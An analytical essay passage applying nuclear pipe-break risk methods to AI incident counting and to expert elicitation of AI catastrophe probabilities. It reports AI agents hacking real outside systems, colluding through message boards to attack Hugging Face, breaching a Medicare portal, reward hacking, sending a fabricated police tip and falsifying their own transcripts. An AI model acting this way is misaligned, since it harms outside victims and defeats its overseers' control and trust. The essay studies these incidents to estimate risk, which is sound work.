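LOCA categories are all based on how fast water flows out of the break, so any two breaks can be ranked. AI incidents have no such measure. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has attempted a scale in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which listed 44 cases in June 2026. METR scores each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception (what it did to avoid notice). Each score has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The definition of a LOCA is similar in that it depends on how much leakage the normal makeup system can handle.

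But two scores do not give a single ranking. An agent that openly takes over a server scores high on overreach, while one that hides a small forbidden action well scores high on deception. An analyst could still count the incidents at or above each tier, as the LOCA panel did with flow, but would need a separate count for each score. The grading within tiers also needs an independent check, because METR used Claude Opus 4.7 for it, and seven of the 44 incidents involved that model.

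Outcomes may be easier to classify consistently. A simple scale might have three levels, which are reaching an outsider's system, reading its private data, and gaining administrator control. The Medicare agent read non-public files, which puts it at the middle level. The Hugging Face agents ran their own code on 41 production machines and gained administrator-level control of some systems, which puts them at the top level. Extending the scale further is difficult because no quantity connects control of a company's servers to a catastrophe in the way that flow in gallons per minute connects a half-inch hole to a severed hot leg.

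American agencies published a definition of an AI "control incident" in October 2026. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, one occurs when an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on its task or human oversight of the agent. A "near-miss" is an event that presented a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident. The definition sets no numerical threshold for "significant", and even a numerical threshold doesn't settle every case. Two reactor databases disagreed about whether the 1991 leak that briefly exceeded 100 gpm was a LOCA.

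The term "uninstructed" could cause more disagreement. The definition excludes actions that an operator or an "adversarial source" directed. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorized code, then ran it after another agent posted a message telling it to go. Analysts could reasonably disagree about whether the second agent was an adversarial source, and therefore about whether to count the first agent's action.

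### Ten runs out of 122

A reactor-year is a natural unit because a plant either operates or it doesn't. The nearest AI equivalent is a run, one attempt by an agent at one task. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, is one of the few accounts that give the number of both incidents and runs. AISI ran a hacking challenge on a simulated network 122 times, using seven models. In 10 of these runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations on the live internet. Nine of the 10 used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

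| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2.9% | 0.1% to 15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8.2% | 4% to 15% |

The exact binomial intervals assume that every run is independent, but the AISI runs were not. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, along with accounts and files that later agents found and used. AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions but stressed that they "were not separate incidents" and that most came from a single line of activity. If all ten runs had a single origin, the rate would be 1 in 122, or 0.8 percent, with an interval from 0.02 to 4.5 percent. The truth is probably between full independence and a single origin, so even for this one test the data are compatible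 with anything from well under 1 percent to about 15 percent.

The rate also applies only to the conditions of the test. AISI deliberately gave the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear unsolvable within the rules. AISI saw no clear indication of similar activity outside testing and did not estimate how likely it would be there.

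Safeguards can change a rate greatly, as leak detection did in the 2025 pipe simulations. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that, in a test built after the attack, the AI model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and instructions used in the public ChatGPT product.

Dividing AISI's 8.2 percent by 100 gives about 1 in 1,200, but this is not a field rate either. OpenAI measured the 100-fold reduction on a different challenge and for a different kind of misconduct, while most of AISI's cases came from one Anthropic model. Ordinary users also rarely ask an agent to break into a network.

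A very rough calculation shows how far apart the rates could be. OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga wrote that there were more than 80 documented incidents across four developers. If there were 80 incidents in two billion runs, the rate would be 1 in 25 million, about two million times lower than AISI's. The count is incomplete and the two figures cover different companies, so the result is not an estimate, but it does show that runs vary far too much to support a single rate per run.

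The Barsebäck-1 study dealt with a similar problem by calculating separate rates for different causes and types of pipe fitting. An AI analyst could do the same for runs with and without internet access, with and without filters, and on solvable and unsolvable tasks. The last distinction looks especially important. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack, and these accounted for 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with one another. A task the models had never solved was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one they had.

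The total exposure should also include runs with safeguards off, because developers do enormous numbers of them. The Medicare agent was internal and lacked the usual safeguards, and its task was ordinary research rather than hacking. An estimate based only on the public's use of AI would have missed all three of the year's best-documented events.

### One attack or 700?

Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reported that early accounts of the attack described only one or two agents. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About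 700 of them joined the attack. Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face counted 17,600 separate actions, most of which failed.

An analyst could therefore record one event, 700 or 17,600. The choice affects both the rate and its apparent precision. With 700 independent events, the 95 percent interval for the expected number would extend about 7 percent to either side of 700. With one event, it runs from 0.025 to 5.6, so the upper limit is more than 200 times the lower.

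To estimate how often attacks begin, it is better to count this as one event than as 700. The agents shared discoveries and divided up the work, and a single agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. If the first few agents had not found a way to communicate, most of the others would probably not have attacked anyone. A risk analyst would likewise count an earthquake that broke five pipes at one plant as one initiating event with worse consequences. The number of agents belongs in the description of the attack's severity.

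The individual agents' behavior still provides information about how such an event spreads. About 58 percent of the agents that used the message board later joined the attack, while some others recognized it as wrong and declined. This percentage could be useful in a model of escalation, but it comes from one episode in which the agents influenced one another. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely heavily on error-prone AI tools to read the transcripts, and their data did not include all the relevant activity.

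Deciding when the event began is harder. OpenAI traced the first message between agents to May 12. Agents obtained forbidden internet access on May 26 and administrator control of a shared internal server on June 26. A security alert followed on June 27, but staff advised that the run did not need to stop. OpenAI later cut off the agents' access and cleared their messages, yet by July 8 agents had found another way to communicate. The model mainly responsible had trained while the first message board existed, so its training probably connected the May and July events. Counting all these events separately would give at least three precursors, while grouping them by cause might give one.

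### Incidents that surface months later

The Medicare breach took place on June 18, US time. OpenAI discovered it 54 days later, on August 11, and told the Australian government after another 30 days, on September 10, for a total delay of 84 days, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*. OpenAI sent its warning to a public mailbox for security tips, where staff first saw it about 36 hours later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported the government's public account on September 24.

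Delays like this make any recent count too low. If incidents occurred at a steady rate and each took 84 days to surface, a count at the end of a four-month period would include less than a third of that period's incidents. According to the Mitiga executive, Anthropic took 72 days to notice that one of its models had sent a fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, and Google took about four months to confirm a breach by its Gemini model.

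Developers also did not disclose everything they knew. In early September, outside researchers described about 17,000 posts that OpenAI agents had left on a dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reported that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not made the episode public. Within days, Fortune (2026) described agent activity on other sites, including a chemistry wiki run by a high school teacher. The Mitiga executive counted more than 80 known incidents, of which developers had disclosed only about 30. His company sells security services and he did not state his criteria, so the ratio is uncertain, but the wiki posts alone show that developers' announcements are incomplete.

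Leak records had a similar weakness. The Swedish database grew partly because its compilers kept finding old failures, so a growing count can mean that people are looking harder. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it went back through old runs after the July attack, just as inspectors in the early 1980s found cracks that had been growing for years. The rise in known AI incidents during 2026 is evidence that such events are more common than people had thought, but weaker evidence that they were becoming more common.

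The available databases depend on what companies and journalists choose to publish. Of the 24 incidents that METR took from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's reports on its own models. This probably reflects Anthropic's openness more than its models' behavior. METR cautions that it cannot rule out much more severe cases that companies missed or kept to themselves. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that sorts news articles into incidents, hazards and background information. One entry is *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025). The monitor would not include an event that no journalist covers.

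Reporting has begun to improve, mostly voluntarily. On September 16, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or worrying behavior and *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out how it will investigate and disclose such behavior. In their October guidance, US agencies asked developers to share control incidents and near-misses with two federal centers, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. Existing legal duties to report cybersecurity incidents still apply, but sharing AI-specific details is optional. In November, ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reported that participants in a federal workshop had also called for common reporting formats and consistent terms for classifying incidents.

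Including near-misses is valuable because they are the AI counterpart of cracks that have not yet leaked. But estimating a frequency also requires a denominator, so each report would need to state how many comparable runs took place and how closely they were examined. METR has asked for something close to this. According to The Decoder, it wants independent investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents and find out how often they occurred. Searching a random sample of runs would be better still, because the results would not depend on which incidents set off an alarm.

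### From an incident to a catastrophe

Even a perfect record of incidents would supply only half of the precursor formula. The other half is the chance that an incident escalates into a catastrophe, and the incident record by itself can put only a weak limit on it. With *n* incidents and no catastrophe, the 95 percent upper limit on that chance is about 3/*n*, which for 80 incidents is just under 4 percent. Multiplying it by the incident rate over a period T gives

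(*n*/T) × (3/*n*) = 3/T

The number of incidents cancels out, leaving the limit that the analyst could have calculated from the absence of catastrophes alone. If the 80 incidents occurred over four months, that limit is nine catastrophes a year, which is too high to be useful. Collecting more incidents helps only if the chance of escalation is estimated from another source.

Reactor analysts had fracture models, records of ruptures in less important pipes, and a formula based on pipe diameter. None was reliable for the largest breaks, but each described a known physical process. For AI, an analyst could split the escalation from incident to catastrophe into stages and count how many incidents pass each one. The Mitiga executive estimates that about half of the known incidents reached an outside party. Far fewer led to control of an outsider's production systems, and none went further. Suppose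 three more stages separate such control from a catastrophe, and the chance of passing each is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 3. The combined chance is then between 1 in a million and 1 in 27, which differ by a factor of about 37,000. Multiplying the chances also assumes that one failure does not make the next more likely, the same assumption that made Riccardella's estimate for two ejected nozzles so low.

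The kind of incident matters too. The Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that they attacked mainly to learn how the scoring worked. An investigator quoted by Fortune noted that the agent only simulated its destructive commands. Such cheating might be common without often leading to anything worse, much as large stress swings in the makeup line cause many leaks but relatively few breaks. On the other hand, the AISI agents' attempt to plant code failed because a human reviewer refused it, and AISI described the margin in several cases as narrow. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators called that attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last.

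A warning might be the last one visible because later agents could hide their actions better. In METR's June list, no agent had effectively erased evidence from its own logs. Two months later, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts they evaluated. If agents get better at this, the precursor record will become less complete as the incidents become more dangerous. A catastrophe might also come with no visible incident first, just as the pipe at Surry ruptured without leaking beforehand.

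### Old pipes and new models

Analysts could combine thousands of reactor-years from different decades because reactor pipes change slowly and engineers understand the physics of their aging well enough to know which past failures are relevant. A stainless steel weld from 1975 was still much the same in 2005. Leading AI models, however, are replaced within months. METR's June list included incidents with Mythos Preview, and by late July AISI was testing Mythos 5. OpenAI has quarantined the model that led the Hugging Face attack, so that model's record will probably not grow much.

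Copies of a model are also much more alike than two pipes, because they share the same weaknesses. Two welds of the same design have different flaws and stresses, so a hundred plants provide something like a hundred separate tests. Running a million copies of one model for a day without trouble provides good evidence about the situations they met that day, but little evidence about a weakness that only some unusual situation would expose. That situation could then affect all the copies at once. In the extreme case, each model generation counts as one trial, and twelve generations without a catastrophe would give a 95 percent upper limit of 22 percent on the probability of a catastrophe per generation.

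This comparison may be too pessimistic, because successive models seem to fail for the same reasons. OpenAI attributes the Hugging Face attack partly to reward hacking, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, and partly to persistence on tasks that seemed impossible. Developers have known about reward hacking for at least a decade. AISI found that difficult or misconfigured tasks also contributed to the behavior of Mythos 5, another company's model. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have both admitted that their models hacked real systems during testing. Records from older models could therefore help predict the failures of new ones, just as cracks at one PWR were relevant to every plant that used the same alloy.

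The argument is convincing about causes but much less so about frequencies, which differ between models. In the same AISI test, agents running Mythos 5 broke the rules in 21 percent of runs and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol in 3 percent. Severity also changes. OpenAI reports that most reward hacks are simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website, but that they have become more complex as its models have become more capable. Reward hacking that once led to a copied answer has now led to an attack on another company, so the share of incidents that are serious in one generation of models is a poor guide to the share in the next.

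The effect of remedies is also uncertain. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents. An analyst who wanted to use the 2026 record for a 2027 model would have to decide how much this training lowers the event rate, as Poloski and colleagues did for pipe repairs when they divided the BWR leak rate by 20. They had years of operating experience with the repaired pipes, whereas an AI developer will probably have replaced its model before it has comparable experience with a remedy.

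## Eliciting the probability of catastrophic AI events

Researchers cannot tell from AI incident records how often an incident becomes a catastrophe, so they have turned to experts, as NRC did for pipe breaks. Some borrowed this approach from the nuclear industry. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), from the research organization SaferAI, cites NRC's 2016 white paper as a precedent for using expert judgment.

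### One question about extinction

The simplest method is to ask for the whole probability at once. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that the 1,321 answers had a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

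The question has no time limit, so nobody can convert the answers into a yearly frequency. It also requires each respondent to imagine the whole path from present systems to the outcome. Here too, the result depends on the averaging rule. The mean is about three times the median, and the geometric mean is zero because some respondents answered zero. Some of them may have meant a probability as small as Panelist J's.

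The choice of respondents can matter even more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard gave a median answer of around 50 percent to a similar question, ten times the researchers' median. The audience had chosen to attend, but this self-selection may not explain the whole gap, because the wording was also slightly different and more than two years had passed. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, the estimates of superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and domain experts differed by roughly a factor of ten.

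Answers to such broad questions can also change quickly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports on surveys in 2022 and 2023 that asked researchers when AI would reach a high general level of ability. The median respondent's date for a 50% chance moved from 2060 to 2047. Rapid progress between the surveys may have justified some of that change, but the review also found that changing a question's wording substantially changes the results.

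### Narrower questions

Later studies set a date or a specific event. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 specialists on 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. The specialists rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters. Raters divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

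If organizations took no new measures, the panel's average probability of catastrophe was 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and about 17 percent for misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that conflict with human ones. If they took practical, affordable measures, the averages were 12 and 9 percent.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* covers one event, a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median estimate of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity was 0.3 percent. It rose to 1.5 percent if an AI model matched the best of five teams of virologists at laboratory troubleshooting, and to 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability as in the influenza scenario, the median was 0.4 percent if AI companies protected their models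 against misuse and the law required DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders.

*Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes an even narrower pilot by SaferAI. The researchers asked experts about one step of a cyberattack, in which criminals who have already entered a company's systems create and install malware. They told the experts that this step succeeds 25 percent of the time without AI, then asked how often it would succeed if the criminals had a language model that could solve a particular puzzle from Cybench, a collection of hacking problems. The pilot used five puzzles, which had taken the fastest human teams between 7 minutes and 5.5 hours to solve.

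The table compares these three studies with NRC's on the main features of its method.

| Feature | NUREG-1829 | Malware pilot | Epidemic study | Survey of 24 risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposition | Plant systems, causes and break sizes | One step of one attack | One event, under 13 possible AI capabilities | 24 risks, each judged whole |
| Reference case | Calculated frequencies, some from service records | 25 percent, from other forecasters | The panel's own 0.3 percent | None |
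| Interviews and reasons | Private one-day interviews, written reasons | Brief written reasons, then group discussion | Survey | Anonymous reasons shared over three rounds |
| Calibration | Practice questions on men's health | None | Some forecasts of AI progress later checked | None |
| Published answers | Individual estimates, three averaging rules | Every answer, arithmetic mean | Group medians | Anonymous data, averaged distributions |

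SaferAI later built nine complete models of cyberattacks, described in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). Each model multiplies the number of attackers by their attempts per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. Nine experts estimated how AI would change these quantities in one scenario, and the team used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates on a larger scale. In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI systems of the time raised the expected damage.

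### Adding, multiplying and choosing a size

The pipe panel could add up the frequencies for different systems because a break in one pipe is a separate event from a break in another, but the 24 AI risks overlap. Using AI to make a biological weapon, for example, could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

With practical measures in place, every risk still had at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and the highest had 12 percent. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 70 percent. If the less likely catastrophes happened only alongside the most likely one, that chance would be 12 percent. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate this combined chance and warned readers against inferring that it was high.

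The levels of harm also mix different kinds of event. A million deaths and a $100 billion loss both count as catastrophic, and an expert could reasonably have included losses that build up over several years. Fraud losses of $20 billion a year, for example, would reach the threshold in five years.

Splitting one attack into steps avoids the overlap, but small errors multiply. Suppose an attack has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of success, and experts believe that AI raises each chance to 90 percent. Their estimate of the chance that the whole attack succeeds then rises from 11 to 35 percent. If AI has no effect, a modest error at each step has tripled the estimated risk. Quantities such as the number of attackers are even harder to estimate. Murray and colleagues found that the nine experts disagreed much more about these than about probabilities, which cannot exceed 100 percent.

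AI researchers could adopt NRC's cumulative size classes without much difficulty. AI studies have used thresholds of 100,000 deaths, a million deaths, 800 million deaths and extinction, mostly with different panels. Saeri and colleagues note that earlier forecasting tournaments gave probabilities of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent by 2030, some of them for much larger catastrophes. Either the difference in size or the choice of people may explain the gap. Asking one panel about several thresholds would help separate the two explanations.

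### Reference cases for events without a record

Forecasters supplied the 25 percent that resembles a base case in the malware pilot, so it was itself a judgment. SaferAI's later cyber models are closer to NRC's method. Their baselines come from incident data and case studies, mostly from before attackers made much use of AI, and an expert checked each baseline.

Human-caused epidemics have no comparable record, so the Forecasting Research Institute's panel had to supply its own baseline. The panel thought the virology capability would multiply the risk by five. This ratio between its two medians may be more useful than either median alone; the NRC likewise hoped that pipe experts could judge ratios better than frequencies. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* reaches a similar ratio by combining estimates for separate steps. If AI enabled many more science graduates to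 make a virus and plan an attack, the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 percent, almost sevenfold. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed that report gave similar medians, but they had just read its estimates, so their judgments were not independent.

Some evidence suggests that forecasts made once the condition is met differ from these conditional estimates. By April 2025, OpenAI's o3 model had matched the virologists, which most of the panel had not expected until after 2030. According to the panel's figures, this should have raised the estimated risk for 2028 from 0.3 to 1.5 percent. Later that year the institute began a survey of 77 other forecasters, using a slightly broader definition of the event, and their median estimate was again 0.3 percent.

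The two panels had different members, so their answers don't show that any individual was inconsistent. Some of the later forecasters may not have known about the test result, or may have thought it mattered less than the first panel had expected. In either case, a regulator could not simply have multiplied the old baseline by five when the model passed the test.

### Forecasts checked against a trial

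The later survey also tests calibration better than the pipe panel's questions about men's health did. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compared the survey's forecasts with the results of a randomized trial. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that are part of reconstructing a virus. Some had only the internet, while others could also use language models.

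| | Completed all three core tasks, internet only | Completed all three core tasks, with language models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists' median | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The forecasters expected language models to more than double the success rate, but the trial found no significant effect. The virologists had the most relevant laboratory knowledge but made the least accurate forecasts, though there were only 17 of them, so this could be chance. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones may help novices more.

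The panel in the first study expected AI to take longer than it did to do well on a troubleshooting test, while the panel in the second overestimated how much AI would help a beginner in a laboratory. An analyst who corrected every expert forecast upward for rapid AI progress would have made the second panel's error worse.

The 15 forecasters who best predicted the trial still disagreed widely about the probability of an outbreak in 2028. Their median was 0.18 percent, and the middle half of their forecasts spanned a factor of about 70, compared with a factor of 200 (0.005 to 1 percent) for all forecasters. A forecaster can know how novices perform in a laboratory without knowing how many people would try to start an epidemic. Weighting the pipe panel's experts by performance would have had the same weakness.

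Of the 65 forecasters who took part again, 26 lowered their outbreak estimates after learning the trial results, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The spread of estimates narrowed considerably. The forecasters had also seen one another's estimates by then, so some of the agreement may be due to conformity rather than learning.

### Private answers and group discussion

The NRC's panelists had months to prepare, whereas the experts in the malware pilot had seven and a half minutes to study each puzzle and give an estimate, five minutes to discuss it and two and a half to revise. Seven experts answered every question, but Murray and colleagues discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood what was being asked. A private interview could have revealed the misunderstanding before the answers were final.

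The experts worked in two groups. For the easiest puzzle, all five usable final estimates were between 25.5 and 28 percent. But for the hardest, the three people in one group gave 70, 70 and 75 percent, while both people in the other gave 38 percent. The group with the higher estimates thought that a model able to solve such a puzzle would greatly help criminals with limited skills. The other group thought that hacking puzzles were too tidy to reveal much about the many connected problems of real malware.

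Discussion probably accounts for some of the agreement within each group. One expert wrote that it had changed which features of a puzzle seemed important. But the groups' initial estimates already differed by the second puzzle, so their members may also have started with different views. Five people are too few to tell. Collecting the estimates in private, as NRC did, would make it easier to separate the effect of discussion from that of the experts' starting views.

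Language models would be a cheap substitute for these panels, but they have some of the same problems. SaferAI's simulated experts gave probabilities close to the human experts'. However, they generally estimated that AI would have less effect on quantities, and they expressed less uncertainty.

Kauk asked 241 language models the extinction question. Their median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. Treating the models as independent experts would give a 95 percent confidence interval for their mean of about 9.6 to 10.8 percent, but that precision would be spurious. Kauk thinks the answers probably reflect what people have written, including published surveys, and 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources.

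### The malware estimate under four rules

Murray and colleagues published every answer from the pilot, so other researchers can combine them differently. The five final estimates for the hardest puzzle were 70, 70, 75, 38 and 38 percent.

| Rule | Chance that the malware step succeeds |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 55.6% |
| Arithmetic mean | 58.2% |
| Average of the log odds | 59.0% |
| Median | 70% |

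The arithmetic mean of the experts' answers is only 5 percent higher than the geometric mean, whereas for the largest PWR breaks it was 52 times higher. The choice of mean matters little here because the highest answer is only twice the lowest. The experts had all started from 25 percent and could not go above 100 percent.

Another drawback of the geometric mean for probabilities of this size is that the result depends on whether we average the chances of success or of failure. The geometric mean of the same experts' chances of success is 55.6 percent. Their chances of failure are 30, 30, 25, 62 and 62 percent, and the geometric mean of these is 38.7 percent, which implies a 61.3 percent chance of success. Averaging the log odds gives the same answer either way.

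The three averages also fall between 38 and 70 percent, a range in which no expert gave an estimate. A reader who saw only "58 percent" would miss the most useful result, that the experts disagreed about whether the puzzles were relevant.

The averaging rule should matter more for the outbreak forecasts. Suppose there were only three forecasters, and they gave the lower quartile, median and upper quartile of 0.005, 0.3 and 1 percent. Their arithmetic mean would be 0.44 percent and their geometric mean 0.11 percent. This is only an illustration, and including the half of the panel with more extreme views would probably widen the gap.

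SaferAI's later cyber models use mixture aggregation, the method the ACRS favored for pipes. Publishing the individual answers as well would let users see who disagrees and why.

### Different accounts of how harm would happen

The pipe panelists mostly agreed on how pipes would break but disagreed on how often. AI experts more often disagree about what would cause a catastrophe. Biosecurity specialists, for example, disagree about how much a novice's success depends on practical skill that can't be learned from written instructions. Saeri and colleagues found some of the sharpest disagreement about catastrophe over risks with no historical rates to guide the panel, such as misalignment and dangerous capabilities.

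An average of expert estimates is harder to interpret when the experts disagree about whether the evidence is relevant. Two pipe experts whose estimates differ by a factor of ten may both be making imperfect measurements of the same process. But if one cybersecurity expert thinks a benchmark reveals an attacker's abilities and another thinks it is nearly irrelevant, the midpoint of their estimates represents a view that neither holds.

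Disagreements about causes can be easier to resolve, though. Within eight weeks, the laboratory trial tested one disputed link in the path to an epidemic, whereas nobody could wait long enough to observe how often a hot leg breaks. Murray and colleagues recommended more studies that directly measure how much AI helps people carry out a task. Researchers could use an elicitation to identify which links are worth testing, even if its estimate of the total risk is poor.

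AI analysts also have no accepted counterpart to fracture mechanics. SaferAI based its attack steps on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hackers' methods. Like the pipe panel's list of aging mechanisms, the catalog covers what can happen but not how often.

No established theory relates a benchmark score to the chance that an attack succeeds, so experts have to estimate that relationship. SaferAI considered about two dozen cybersecurity benchmarks and used only two. Neither covers social engineering, in which attackers trick people into giving them access, so the experts had to infer a model's skill at deception from its skill at technical problems. Analysts also lack a historical baseline for a loss of human control over AI, though they have one for ordinary cybercrime.

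Unlike cracks in a weld, which do not respond to inspection, attackers can also adapt by trying another route when one is blocked. In SaferAI's models, an attack succeeds only if every listed step does, which keeps the calculation manageable but may understate the danger from attackers who can improvise.

Developers may also add safeguards in response to a high estimate, which could lower the frequency before anyone can check the estimate. Experts need to state which AI models and safeguards their estimate assumes, and revise it when either changes.

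### Stated and unstated probabilities

An estimate can mislead even when researchers explain its limits, for example if a policymaker quotes only the number. Saeri and colleagues state that their probabilities summarize beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. Yet they also argue that a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks, which normally assume that a probability is a reasonable estimate of how often something happens. Their panel may also have been unusually worried, since some members volunteered and all rated risks in their own fields.

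AI companies that refuse to estimate the risk still have to judge it. Murray and colleagues point out that companies commonly test a model for dangerous capabilities and add safeguards if it crosses a threshold. Choosing the threshold and deciding whether the safeguards are good enough both require a view of the remaining risk. If nobody states that view, outsiders cannot compare it with evidence or with another company's.

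The epidemic study shows how a numerical estimate can make the judgment explicit. With safeguards, the experts' median estimate of the risk was 0.4 percent a year, compared with a baseline of 0.3 percent. Because the epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, the remaining increase of 0.1 percentage points corresponds to at least 100 expected deaths a year. A company or regulator could then argue that the benefits justify the risk, that the estimate is wrong, or that the safeguards need to be stronger.

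This is a good reason to write estimates down, but it does not make them accurate enough for every decision. SaferAI advises against basing decisions on the exact figures from its cyber models at this stage. The outbreak forecasts are no more precise. If a regulator allowed a model only when the yearly risk was below 0.1 percent, many of the 77 forecasters would support approval and many would oppose it.
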